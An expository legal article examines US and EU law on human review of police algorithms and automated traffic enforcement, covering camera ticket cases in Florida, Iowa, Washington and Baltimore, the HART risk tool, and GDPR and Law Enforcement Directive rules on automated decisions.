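# Human review of police algorithms and automated traffic enforcement in US and EU case law

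## Where the duty to have a human reviewer comes from

Police forces and city traffic departments use software to pick out speeding cars, wanted faces, suspicious air passengers and people who may commit crimes. Most of these programs keep a human in the loop, meaning that the output takes effect only once a person has acted on it. An officer approves the ticket, or looks at the hit (a match that the software reports between, say, a face and a photo database) before making an arrest. Courts in the United States and the European Union have had to decide when the law requires a human reviewer, and what follows when the reviewer merely passes on a result from the machine or from the vendor, the private company that runs it. The rules they apply come from several largely unconnected bodies of law, and many are older than the software.

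### One speeding ticket, from radar to fine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) allowed six cities to try out speed cameras until 2032. San Francisco was the first to switch them on and began fining drivers in August 2025.

When radar shows a car going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit, the camera photographs its rear license plate and sends the picture and the speed reading over the cellular network to back-end software, according to the *Surveillance Impact Report* from San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA). An employee of the vendor checks the file, and then an SFMTA employee checks it again. Viktoriya Wise, SFMTA's streets director, told Pena (2025), in *SF speed cameras now giving citations*, that reviewers make sure the plate is readable and the car was at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. The registered owner then gets a notice in the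 mail within 15 days of the violation, with a penalty of $50 to $500. SFMTA's *Detailed Explanation of Speeding Tickets* classes this as a civil penalty, so it doesn't lead to a criminal record.

An owner who objects can have three more people review the case. The agency must first review the notice free of charge and cancel it if satisfied that the violation did not occur. The owner can then request a hearing before an independent examiner, whose pay may not depend on how many fines the examiner upholds, but normally has to pay the penalty before the hearing. Finally, the owner can appeal to the superior court, which hears the case afresh for a $25 fee. A person could therefore stop the fine at five points, but only the initial checks by the vendor and the agency come before the notice goes out, and most drivers will never use the other three.

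The California Legislature requires the city to have "the final decision over all enforcement activities". A city employee issues the notice, and a contractor may process it only afterwards. The camera supplier may not earn money per ticket. Yet when Pena asked Wise whether the two reviewers were deciding, Wise replied, "They are not deciding. Technology is deciding". An answer given to a television reporter is weak evidence of how the staff work, but this one fairly describes what the photograph allows them to do. A reviewer can see that the software has misread a plate, but cannot check the radar's speed reading from a still picture of the back of a car. For an accurate reading, the driver depends on the inspections that the statute requires every 60 days and on a yearly laboratory calibration.

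The time available for each review also matters. San Francisco issued 16,555 citations in August 2025 (Pena, 2025, *How much revenue was made after 16K citations in 1 month*). SFMTA had planned to run the program with six parking control officers, a citations clerk and a few others. If the six officers did all the checking, each had about 90 citations a day, which is few enough to check properly. But the agency also mailed warnings, and from June through August it issued 260,142 warnings and citations combined. If warnings got the same check, each officer had closer to 470 a day.

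Even a patient reviewer would miss some errors. Blyn (2026) reported in *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* that police in Colorado Springs discovered more than 2,000 incorrect citations. A billing fault like this may not show in any photograph.

### One risk score

A forecast about a person is harder to check than a picture of a car. Lynskey (2019), in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in England built with statisticians from the University of Cambridge. The model was built from about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. It uses 34 predictors for each person in custody, of which 29 concern past offending and the other five are age, gender, two forms of postcode and the number of police intelligence reports. It assigns each person a risk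 level, and those at moderate risk can enter a rehabilitation program instead of going through the usual process. People intervene when they choose the predictors and when a custody officer decides what to do with the risk level.

An officer needs to review HART's scores because its developers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, and its measured accuracy was 62.8 percent. They accept that an officer who treated every score as final would put too many low- and medium-risk people in the high-risk group. But the officer has no equivalent of a license plate to check the score against, only a file, much of which the model has already used. Lynskey notes that the Chicago police went further and sent warning letters to people on a "heat list" of those the department's analysis linked to serious crime.

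Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, is the obvious danger in human review. HART's own researchers worried that officers might, "consciously or otherwise", leave risky decisions to the algorithm. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often make this worse by adding a person to correct a machine's faults without considering how the two will work together. They also point out that reviewers serve different purposes, which may include catching errors, giving the affected person the dignity of a human answer, or simply taking the blame. A reviewer who serves one purpose well can be useless for the others, and legal rules seldom specify which purpose the review is meant to serve.

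### American law: no general right

None of the usual legal grounds in the US gives a person a general right to have a human review an algorithm's output. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey that found more than forty government policies requiring human involvement in particular algorithmic decisions, but each applies only in its own field. Anyone those policies don't cover has to base a complaint on older law.

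The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to wrongdoing. An arrest requires the higher standard of probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran a truck's license plate through a database, learned that the owner's driving license was no longer valid, assumed that the owner was driving and pulled the truck over. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Glover* page. It held that the assumption was enough to justify the stop because the deputy had no information that negated it.

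The Fourth Amendment therefore brings in human judgment only indirectly. Courts look at what the officer knew at the time of the stop, and *Glover* did not require a second check of the database. But if the deputy had seen that the driver was plainly not the car's owner, the deputy would no longer have had grounds for the stop. This helps people whom the police stop or arrest, but it does little for car owners who are fined by mail, except in the several states whose camera laws require probable cause.

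Due process looks more promising for that owner. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's property without it, which in practice means notice and a fair chance to be heard. But the leading camera case, *Idris v. City of Chicago, Ill* (Easterbrook, 2009), went badly for drivers. Chicago charged the owner of a car that ran a red light $90 no matter who was driving. The plaintiffs said that punishing owners for other people's driving violated a basic liberty, and the federal appeals court called the argument "a dud". They also objected to the use of photographs as evidence. According to Government Technology, the court answered that due process allows administrative decisions on paper or photographic records, and that the pictures were at least as reliable as live testimony. Chicago did have a second reviewer, since the vendor judged each recording first and a city department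 then confirmed it, according to the City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Enforcement* page. But the arguments about owner liability and photographs did not depend on that review, so *Idris* gives little support to the view that the Constitution requires one or to the view that a careless one is acceptable.

Due process does protect the hearing afterwards, and drivers are still testing in court how far that protection goes. In November 2026 a Florida judge refused to dismiss a suit over how Hillsborough County handles appeals against school bus camera tickets (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*). The ruling lets the case continue without deciding who should win.

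People who bring federal claims of this kind against police or cities usually sue under 42 U.S.C. section 1983, which allows suits for violations of federal rights but creates no rights itself. A plaintiff who complains that nobody checked a computer match must therefore show that the resulting stop, arrest or penalty violated the Fourth Amendment or another federal guarantee. To hold the city liable, the plaintiff must also show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation.

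The strictest American rules on human review come from state statutes. A city has only the enforcement powers that state law gives it, and it may not be free to delegate them to a company. In 2014 a Florida appeals court threw out a red light ticket because state statutes required an enforcement officer to issue it and the city had outsourced too much of the job, according to midpage's summary of *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem*. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2018 that a contractor may review images as long as a city officer makes the final decision, WUSF (2018) reported. In *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*, another Florida court described the issue as whether the state's camera act authorizes a city to let a vendor screen the data. Because these cases turn on state statutes about who may issue a ticket, a driver in a state with a differently worded statute cannot simply rely on them.

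### European law: a ban with a way around it

EU law addresses automated decisions directly. The detailed rules rest on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8) and guarantees an effective remedy before a court (Article 47). The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. Lynskey explains that it therefore did not apply to police files held for domestic purposes until the EU legislated on police data. Two instruments from 2016 now govern most of this area.

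Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision (one made without meaningful human involvement) that has legal or similarly significant effects. EU regulators read this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and the Court of Justice agreed in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, sets out the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

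Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets a parallel rule. Member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless EU or national law authorizes them with appropriate safeguards. The safeguards must include "at least the right to obtain human intervention". Such decisions may use sensitive data, such as data about ethnic origin or health, only with suitable protective measures, and the article bans outright any profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data.

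Police work ordinarily falls under the Directive, which applies when a "competent authority" handles personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences, or to carry out criminal penalties. The GDPR excludes that activity. Because both the body and its purpose count, a police force that passes data to social services for their work comes under the GDPR, Lynskey notes, and so does a private company that analyzes data for crime-fighting without a legal mandate to exercise public powers. Neither instrument covers national security. Traffic fines can be hard to classify, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law and a member state cannot settle the matter by calling a fine administrative.

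The Directive is stricter than the GDPR in one way, since it has no exception for consent, which would mean little when given to the police, but it is looser in others. Article 11 does not expressly grant the rights to be heard and to contest the decision, although recital 38, a non-binding explanatory passage, mentions them. More important, the right to "obtain" human intervention can be a right to ask for it later, so a member state may authorize a fully automated adverse decision and provide a human reviewer only to people who complain.

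An authority can also avoid the ban by having a person take part in the decision. According to Lynskey, whether Article 11 covers a HART score depends on what the custody officer does with it. The article applies if officers habitually defer to the score, because the decision is then automated in fact, but not if they exercise judgment. Palmiotto finds that most systems in use assist officials rather than replace them, and that governments rely on this when challenged. The British Home Office defended a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties of human oversight for some police systems, but the data protection rules still give authorities more reason to involve a person than to care what that person does.

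### Three separate questions

Disputes about human review tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence:

1. Must a person review the output at all?
2. Is the review real?
3. Can anyone prove it afterwards?

A court can usually tell from the statute or directive whether a person must review a system's output. Whether that review is meaningful depends on what happens in the particular office. The reviewer must examine the evidence and have the competence, time and power to reject the output. Review is nominal when a person formally approves the output but only passes it on, even though the approval button can be the same one used for meaningful review.

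Proof of human review requires what can be called documented authority, meaning the reviewer's formal power to decide and a record of who used it and why. The California programs do better on this than many. SFMTA's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2024) requires individual logins and a log of all activity in the camera system. The *Los Angeles Speed Safety System Use Policy* (2026), from the city's transportation department (LADOT), adds a record of each user's training and lists enforcement determinations, "manual or automated", among its data types. Such a log can record that an employee opened a file at 10:14 and approved it at 10:15, but not what the employee looked at in between. The driver may have no chance to ask, because the California Legislature excused the employee who issued the notice from the hearing and made the notice sufficient evidence unless the driver rebuts it.

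The best evidence that review works would be the cases that reviewers rejected. California cities must destroy the photographs from those cases within five business days to protect privacy. Each city's evaluation for the legislature must count the notices overturned at each stage of appeal, but it need not count those that staff rejected before mailing.

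## Red light cameras in Florida: Arem and Jimenez

In two Florida appeals over red light cameras, the judges learned how many of the vendor's images the police had rejected, the kind of figure that California's cities need not report. They took the number as evidence that the police were really making the decisions. Both appeals came after *City of Hollywood v. Arem*, the 2014 ruling in which another Florida court threw out a ticket because it thought the officer's approval counted for little. All three cases depended on a state statute and on how far a city may delegate its police power to a company.

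That statute is the Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act, which *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* sets out at length. It took effect on July 1, 2010, and is named after a man killed by a red light runner. The Act allows cities and counties to use cameras, but only a "traffic infraction enforcement officer" may issue a citation. The officer need not be a sworn police officer but must complete training in traffic enforcement and in presenting cases in court. Most of the litigation concerns one sentence, which provides that the Act "does not prohibit a review of information" from the camera by a city's employee or agent before the officer issues the citation. The Legislature did not define "review", which could mean checking that the plate is legible or judging whether the driver broke the law.

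### An officer clicks "Accept"

The city of Hollywood, Florida, hired American Traffic Solutions (ATS), an Arizona company, to provide red light cameras. ATS looked at the images first and sent the city the ones that seemed to show a violation. If a city officer clicked "Accept", ATS's computer mailed a notice to the car's owner. Eric Arem received a notice and did not respond, CBS News reported, so the company's system generated a traffic citation with the officer's electronic signature and badge number. Arem denied the violation and asked for a trial. The county judge heard the officer testify and dismissed the citation.

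Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal agreed with the county judge. Under Hollywood's contract, ATS made "the initial determination" that an image met the city's ordinance and was good enough to prove a violation. An image it rejected "shall not be processed any further". The appeals court reasoned that ATS therefore chose which cases the officer saw and, in effect, who might face prosecution. ATS then looked up the vehicle's owner, created the citation and sent it to the owner and the court, and the officer never saw the finished document. The appeals court concluded that the officer "merely acquiesces in the vendor's decision to issue the citation".

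The vendor's selection of images supports the ruling less than it seems to, because a vendor that withholds an image can only spare a driver a notice. Nobody in Hollywood could receive a notice unless an officer clicked to approve it. The ruling therefore depended on finding that the click was a formality, and the evidence for that is hard to judge. The judges in *Trinh* suspected that the Fourth District had inferred it from the contract, apparently without testimony from ATS on how the program worked. Their concern is fair, but the Fourth District attributed the finding to the county judge, who had heard the officer in person.

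The court held that dismissal was the right remedy because the officer had no authority to issue a citation produced in this way. It left open whether a vendor could send the citation data to the court, according to midpage. At least one trial judge had objected to that step alone. In a case that Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court describes, an Orange County officer, Ellie Cardenas, testified in August 2013 to personally deciding that the driver committed the infraction. The judge dismissed the citation anyway because the vendor had sent it to the court.

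In April 2015 the Supreme Court of Florida declined to review the ruling (*City of Hollywood vs. Eric Arem*, 2015). A district court's decision binds trial judges throughout Florida until another district disagrees, so *Arem* affected cities beyond Hollywood. Courthouse News reported that the ruling had put the state's camera system largely on hold. But many cities evidently kept their cameras running. Local governments reported issuing 963,039 notices in the fiscal year of the ruling, up from 940,814 the year before, according to the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles' *Red Light Camera Summary Report* (2019).

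### Aventura's contract and guidelines

Luis Torres Jimenez received a ticket for turning right at a no-turn-on-red intersection in Aventura, near Miami. The county judge followed *Arem* and dismissed the ticket. The city appealed, and Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal in *State ex rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016).

Aventura also used ATS, and its 2008 contract contained the clause that the Fourth District later objected to. The city replaced that clause in July 2010, less than three weeks after the Act took effect. Under the new wording, ATS made only an initial decision on whether to forward an image, and was to withhold those that "clearly fail" to establish an infraction. The contract stated in capital letters that only the authorized city employee could decide whether to issue a notice.

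A city can put that in a contract without changing how the office works. The sorting guidelines, which the city and ATS called the Business Rules Questionnaire, are better evidence because they left ATS's staff with little to judge. For each common situation, ATS suggested several possible rules. The city usually picked one, though it wrote some itself. For example, Aventura could define the start of an intersection as the painted stop line, the line of the curb, the crosswalk, or whichever the tires would reach first. It chose the stop line, so ATS's staff had to check whether the front tires were still behind that line when the light was red. Staff were trained with the slogan "when in doubt, send it out", and they sent the image to the police if the tires were touching the line or if no guideline covered the situation.

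ATS sorted the images into a "working" database for police review and a "non-working" one. Officers could open the non-working database for other investigations but did not search it for violations. To review the working images, an officer logged in with a personal user name and password and looked at the photographs and a twelve-second video. Clicking "accept" put the officer's electronic signature and badge number on the notice and any later citation.

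The system thus recorded who had approved each ticket. Officer Jeanette Castro, who had thirteen years on the force, gave the reason for approving Jimenez's ticket only in court, when she went through the video. The light had been red for 5.7 seconds when the car turned, and a sign prohibited the turn. Castro testified that she alone had decided there was probable cause, and that the same factors would have justified a ticket at the roadside.

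The Third District held that a city may use a vendor to sort images "where, as here", its program has four features:

1. The contract, the city's guidelines and actual practice confine the vendor to essentially clerical choices.
2. The vendor passes every close call to the police.
3. A police officer decides whether there is probable cause and whether to issue the notice and the citation.
4. The officer's decision is a "full, professional review" by an identified person who is responsible for it and does not merely acquiesce in the vendor's view.

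The court was describing a program it found lawful, so a city that lacked one of these features would not automatically lose. But the judges called the officer's independence the most important difference from Hollywood's program. They accepted the Fourth District's principle that a vendor may not have "unfettered discretion" over who gets a citation, and thought *Arem* was right on its evidence.

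The courts were less receptive to the complaint about printing and mailing. Jimenez argued that only an officer may "issue" a citation, so the officer must also send it. The court replied that this would, in effect, require officers to seal and stamp the envelopes. A judge who issues a writ does not deliver it in person, and the Act reserves only the decision for the officer. By the same reasoning, ATS's server could send the electronic copy to the court clerk.

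### The Aventura numbers

The trial court's findings and the testimony allow a rough monthly count of what happened to the images:

| Stage | Images a month | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras record | about 8,000 | 100% |
| ATS sets aside | about 3,000 | 37.5% |
| Police review | about 5,000 | 62.5% |
| Police approve | 3,250 to 3,500 | 41 to 44% |
| Police reject | 1,500 to 1,750 | 19 to 22% |

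Aventura's police approved 65 to 70 percent of the images ATS forwarded, which is good evidence that they did not simply pass on its results. Judge Linda Wells, who wrote separately, thought that this alone refuted the idea that a vendor decides whom to prosecute by choosing which images to forward.

The rate is less useful as a measure of how carefully the officers reviewed the images. ATS sent them every doubtful image, and nine of the guidelines required it to forward easily recognized scenarios, such as those with police cars and fire engines. If 1,500 of the 5,000 images were obvious rejections of this sort, an officer could reject those at a glance, approve the rest without examining them and still have a 70 percent approval rate. The rate is also an average for the whole force, so it might not reveal one officer who approved nearly everything.

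The approval rate provides no information about the 3,000 images that ATS set aside, since it would be the same whether they all showed green lights or all showed flagrant violations. Someone would have to review a sample of those images to find out what they showed. ATS gave a reason for setting each image aside, and a police sergeant periodically looked at those reasons, but the court reported no error rate from these checks.

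At oral argument, Judge Thomas Logue, who wrote the main opinion, asked about a driver who turns right at ten miles an hour and whose image ATS puts in what he called the "non-prosecute box", WFSU reported. Wells answered that a driver who receives a ticket has no right to complain that others escaped. This is persuasive if the worry is a wrongful fine, since an image that no officer reviews cannot lead to one, but it does not address whether ATS applies the city's rules evenly.

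The sergeant testified that reviewing all 8,000 images would overwhelm the city. Playing 5,000 twelve-second clips once takes about 17 hours a month, and the other 3,000 would add ten. Review would take longer in practice because an officer also has to look at the photographs and will replay some of the clips, but regularly checking a sample of the set-aside images still looks feasible.

### Oldsmar: disagreeing with Arem outright

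Three months after the Aventura decision, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal upheld a very similar ATS program in *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh*. The court thought *Arem* was wrong to treat the vendor's screening as a decision about whom to prosecute.

In Oldsmar, ATS sent the city all of its data, including the images it had set aside, so an officer could check the sorting. Hollywood may have lacked this safeguard. ATS also gave new staff a week of training and eight weeks of one-on-one review, then audited each of them thirty times a week. Some sorting rules were less mechanical than checking a tire against a line. Staff had to recognize and set aside videos that showed a funeral procession or a flagman waving a car through.

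Oldsmar's officers found no probable cause in about half of the images that reached them, a higher rejection rate than Aventura's. The driver, Tammy Vo Trinh, argued there was no evidence that the officer in this case had done anything except click. The court's account of the hearing partly supports this. The court describes testimony from Debbie Duff, a senior manager at ATS, but none from Deputy Jonathan Lopes, whose electronic signature was on the citation. Castro had explained the decision in the Aventura case, but in the Oldsmar case the court relied on how the program worked in general, including the rejection rate, which is weaker evidence that Lopes looked at this particular video.

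### The Florida Supreme Court's answer in 2018

By the time the case reached the Florida Supreme Court, Jimenez had dropped the claim that Aventura unlawfully delegated its police power. Jimenez argued instead that "review" in the Act means only a check that the images are complete and usable, and that letting each city write its own guidelines violates the state's requirement that traffic laws be uniform. The court rejected both arguments in 2018. It held that a vendor may review images for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause for a citation.

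The court found the word "review" ambiguous on its own, so it looked at the surrounding text. Just before that word, the Act lists two kinds of right turn on red for which a city may not issue a ticket. The court took this as a sign that the Legislature expected the agent to look at what the driver did. Jimenez pointed to an early draft of the bill that would have let a contractor's technician sign the statement supporting a ticket. But the draft helped the city, because the Legislature had dropped that power and kept the agent's review.

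The court disapproved *Arem* only "to the extent it is inconsistent with this opinion". It thereby rejected the view that a vendor who sorts images under a city's written guidelines has in effect decided whom to charge. Under the 2018 ruling, a citation is still invalid if the vendor makes the probable cause decision, so *Arem* might have had the same outcome on the facts as the Third District understood them.

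How much a city must do to control its vendor is less clear. Justice Barbara Pariente's lead opinion approved sorting "in accordance with written guidelines" from the local government, but only two other justices joined it in full. A fourth justice agreed only with the result. Justice Charles Canady, in a concurrence that the remaining two justices joined, saw no need to examine the city's relationship with its vendor. In their view, a city may have a company screen images "in any way the local government sees fit", as long as the company does not issue citations. Given this split, it is doubtful that a city would lose for lacking written guidelines.

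The Third District's stricter conditions survive only in part. An officer must still make the probable cause decision, since the Act requires it and no justice suggested otherwise. But the lead opinion loosened the limit to clerical choices, and its holding includes neither the rule that close calls go to the police nor the "full, professional review". The court repeated the Third District's description of the officers' work as "far from a mere rubber stamp", and it approved that court's decision without criticizing the conditions. A driver who could prove that an officer approved images without opening them would therefore have a reasonable argument that no officer had made the probable cause decision. Neither Jimenez nor Trinh had such proof, and the court did not specify in its 2018 ruling how closely an officer must examine the images.

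The ruling also led a federal judge to dismiss a much larger case, a proposed class action against camera companies and more than 80 local governments, according to *Putting the Brakes on Red-Light Camera Lawsuits* by Carlton Fields, the law firm that represented ATS.

### Sixteen cities, sixteen sets of guidelines

Lee Stein, whose car had turned right on red at an Aventura intersection where a sign forbade it, tried to reopen the question of uniformity. Stein collected the guidelines of sixteen cities in Miami-Dade County. Most used the stop line to mark the start of the intersection, but Homestead used the line of the curb and Key Biscayne the crosswalk. The speed threshold at which ATS sent a right turn on red to the police varied more. It was 10 miles per hour in West Miami, 15 in Aventura and 25 in Key Biscayne. The county judge asked how a driver was supposed to know this and dismissed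 the ticket, reasoning that the guidelines resembled local traffic laws, which the state forbids where they conflict with its own.

Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed in *City of Aventura v. Stein* (2020). The court held that the guidelines are a city's instructions to its contractor and do not change what counts as an illegal turn. If a driver in Aventura turns on red at 16 miles per hour, the video goes to an officer, who may still decline to issue a ticket. Officers do not review slower turns because the city has chosen to use their time elsewhere, much as it chooses which intersections get a camera. When the judges asked, Stein's lawyer could not give an example of a driver who would get an undeserved ticket because of the guidelines.

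The court was probably right about Stein's ticket, but in practice these speeds work as enforcement thresholds. A driver who rolls through a red light at 20 miles per hour may be fined in Aventura but is very unlikely to be fined in Key Biscayne. The court did not call the sorting conclusive, because the police can open both databases. But Aventura's officers did not review the set-aside images for citations, so their access to those images would rarely change the outcome.

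Jimenez did not dispute the violation. Stein pleaded not guilty but did not contest that the images showed probable cause. The courts in their cases decided whether the programs were lawful, but not what happens when an officer approves a mistaken image.

### What local governments reported

For the year to June 2018, the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles asked local governments who reviewed their camera images before a notice went out, and allowed more than one answer. Of the 49 that had cameras running, 43 named law enforcement officers, 23 named other government employees and five named employees of the vendor. *Arem* and *Jimenez* both bar a vendor's employees from issuing citations, and no government reported that they did.

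The figure of five is probably too low if it is meant to cover the initial screening. Thirty-six of the 49 used ATS, whose staff screened the images in Hollywood, Aventura and Oldsmar, and it would be odd if they did so almost nowhere else. Some officials may have thought the question was about the final decision. More surprisingly, three governments reported that vendor employees reviewed notices that drivers had contested.

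Few drivers contest the notices. The same governments issued 1,159,392 notices that year and recorded only 26,177 contests, or about 2 percent, although they could not give the status of more than 400,000 notices. For nearly all the other drivers, the officer's approval was the last human review of the evidence. Drivers won about a quarter of the contests that had ended, but some may have won for reasons unrelated to the image, so this figure is not an error rate for the officers.

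### School buses and school zones in 2026

In 2023 Florida's lawmakers also authorized speed cameras in school zones and cameras on school buses to catch drivers who pass a stopped bus. *Roadways maintained as school zones; speed detection system enforcement*, published by the Florida Senate (2025), again authorizes a traffic infraction enforcement officer to issue citations. After the 2018 ruling, a driver has little to gain from challenging the vendor's role, and successful challenges so far have rested on other grounds.

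The most effective challenge has been about the radar. Florida's administrative code requires the state to approve speed-measuring devices before they are used as evidence. In *Are Florida school speed zone cameras operating illegally*, LaGrone reported that a lawyer from The Ticket Clinic, the firm that had represented Stein, argued that the device that clocked a client at 42 mph in a 30 mph zone lacked this approval. A Broward County hearing officer agreed and, according to The Ticket Clinic (2026), dismissed all the affected citations on the April 24 docket. WFTV's *Judge clears path for school zone speed cameras in Osceola County* reports that a judge there found the placement of the cameras legal but threw out tickets over the same question of state approval.

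These rulings concern the speed reading, the part of a speed camera ticket that a reviewing officer is least able to check. Castro could see on video that the light was red, but an officer reviewing a school zone ticket has to take the speed from the device and cannot tell from the picture whether the radar is accurate.

The rulings have not stopped the programs. Osceola suspended its cameras, but Orlando approved a program shortly afterward and switched it on in August 2026, according to WFTV's *School zone speed cameras go live in Orlando as legal questions continue* (2026). That month, LaGrone's *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* (2026) reported that drivers' lawsuits faced dismissals and delays while the number of citations grew into the millions.

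In a proposed federal class action over school bus cameras, drivers call Polk County's program a "scheme" to raise revenue, LaGrone reported in *It's a cash cow*. Some drivers have waited nearly a year to appeal a $225 ticket, and most of those who appeal lose, according to LaGrone's *What's the point*. In November 2026, a judge allowed the Hillsborough County suit over the handling of appeals of school bus camera tickets to proceed. The driver is now seeking class action status, LaGrone reported.

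## Officer approval in other American camera programmes

When six vehicle owners challenged the speed cameras on Interstate 380 in Cedar Rapids, Iowa had no camera statute like Florida's. They relied instead on a general rule of Iowa law that a public body may give a private party routine ("ministerial") tasks, but not decisions that need judgment or discretion. The owners argued that the city broke this rule by letting its vendor, Gatso USA, choose which drivers the police would consider fining.

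### Cedar Rapids

In *Behm v. City of Cedar Rapids* (Appel, 2019), the Iowa Supreme Court rejected the argument. The city's cameras photographed cars going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. Gatso discarded an image if the plate was unreadable, if a police database could not match it to an owner, or if it showed an emergency vehicle with its lights on. Gatso sent the rest to a web application, where a police officer approved or rejected each one. If the officer approved an image, Gatso mailed the owner a notice with the officer's signature.

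The court considered this sorting ministerial. Choosing the 11-mile threshold took judgment, but the city had approved it. Gatso's fee troubled the judges more. The company received $30, and later $25, for each violation that a driver paid, which brought it more than $10 million in about six years. Appel wrote that this gave Gatso a reason to forward as many citations as possible, but was reassured that an officer reviewed each case before a citation went out.

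How reassuring that is depends on what the officers did. The plaintiffs called their review "cursory", and the court cited no rejection rate, time per case or officer's testimony when it discussed delegation. It did report that Gatso forwarded about 60 percent of its images, but that figure describes the vendor's sorting. An older Iowa case, *Bunger v. Iowa High School Athletic Association* (1972), could have justified a closer look. The court there considered "the realities of the situation" and held that schools had no real choice about following an athletic association's rules, although they were formally free to leave. In the camera case, the court could have asked in the same way whether officers were really free to reject what Gatso sent them.

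At least one ticket was dismissed after a police officer had approved the evidence. Burton Brooks, a disabled veteran on vacation, wrote to the city that the camera might have malfunctioned. A volunteer hearing officer dismissed his ticket because the same evidence "could not prove the citizen's fault", though the hearing officer may simply have been lenient.

Cedar Rapids won even though it had no written rules for the vendor's sorting. Such rules were among the features that the Florida appeals court praised in *Jimenez*. Appel thought they might have been preferable but did not require them. Justice Mansfield wrote a separate opinion, which one colleague joined on this point. He would have asked only whether a city official makes "the ultimate call", and he compared the vendor to an outside DNA lab. If a vendor used real judgment in its sorting, Mansfield would still uphold the program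 as long as an officer had the last word, but the majority's reasoning leaves room for a challenge.

The justices split three to three on whether the city had also delegated too much of the radar calibration, so the lower court's ruling for the city stood. Mansfield thought that poor calibration might be a reason to exclude a speed reading from evidence but had nothing to do with delegation. His approach seems more useful, because a driver with a wrong reading needs the ticket dismissed, whoever calibrated the radar.

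The same court had found no unlawful delegation in a companion case five months earlier, according to Justia's *City of Cedar Rapids v. Leaf* (2018). WRVO (2017) reported that Gatso's lawyer told the justices that a police officer reviewed and approved every citation. Appel describes *Falkner v. City of Chicago* (2015), in which a federal judge upheld a red light program even though no police officer had approved its citations. The judge did so because state and local law set detailed rules and two technicians reviewed each case. A police officer's approval is therefore one way to answer a delegation claim, but not a general constitutional requirement.

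### Signatures from Arizona and from a dead officer

In Spokane, Washington, drivers won because of where the officer's signature was applied. An officer looked at the photographs and pressed an "accept" button. This signaled ATS, the vendor in the Florida cases, to apply the officer's electronic signature in Arizona to a $124 ticket and mail it. The drivers' lawyers argued that state law required anyone signing under penalty of perjury to do so in Washington. A city prosecutor replied that only the reviewing officer could use the system's password. Superior Court Judge Jerome Leveque sided with the drivers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ticket-signing system jeopardizes Photo Red*.

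The Washington Court of Appeals declined to hear Spokane's appeal. The Spokesman-Review's *Court won't hear Photo Red appeal* reported that the city then had its officers print out their signatures at its Public Safety Building and kept its cameras running. The ruling covered three drivers' tickets, and others ticketed under the old system had to bring their own challenges. Nobody appears to have disputed that an officer had looked at the photographs, so the new procedure met the signature law without making the review more careful.

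Baltimore's red light citations carried a sworn statement that a police officer had reviewed the images. About 2,000 of them may have carried the signature of Officer James Fowler, who had died in a car accident in September 2010. Reporters saw one for a violation on January 12, 2011, according to WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011). A retired officer who knew the ticketed driver had recognized Fowler's name.

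The police blamed a computer glitch at the vendor and told WBAL-TV that their internal copies named the officer who had reviewed each case. If so, the review itself may have been sound, but the driver received only the copy with the false name and could not tell from it who had made the decision. These facts come from reporters and the police, not from a court. The legal experts WBAL-TV quoted said only that the tickets might be hard to enforce.

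### Baltimore's speed cameras

The following year, a Baltimore speed camera ticketed Daniel Doty, a lawyer whose car was stopped at a red light. The ticket's evidence included a three-second video of the motionless car. The vendor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, said that every citation went through two reviews, one by an officer who had to swear that the car was going at least 12 miles per hour over the limit. A police spokesman said that one officer could review up to 1,200 tickets in a day, according to Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012).

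An officer who reviewed 1,200 tickets in an eight-hour shift without a break would have 24 seconds for each. That is enough time to watch a three-second video and notice that the car isn't moving, but it leaves little time to compare the plate with the registration, look for a second vehicle in the radar's path or replay a doubtful clip. The spokesman gave a maximum, so officers may have had longer on most days.

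Baltimore's inspector general later described a faster pace. Two officers each spent about three hours a day reviewing a total of 2,500 tickets, or roughly nine seconds per ticket, which the inspector general judged inadequate. Spending two minutes on each ticket would have taken more than ten officers working full eight-hour shifts.

Many of the tickets were wrong, although the share is disputed. In December 2012 Xerox admitted an error rate of 5.2 percent at five cameras that had produced at least 15,000 tickets, according to *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*. The consulting firm URS then audited the system for the city and found that more than 10 percent of the 2012 tickets were wrong, about forty times the rate that officials had claimed. CityLab (2014) reported that the auditors classed another 26 percent as "questionable". The city kept the audit secret until Broadwater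 and Calvert (2014) published its results in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*. They calculated that a 10 percent error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets among the roughly 700,000 issued in fiscal 2012.

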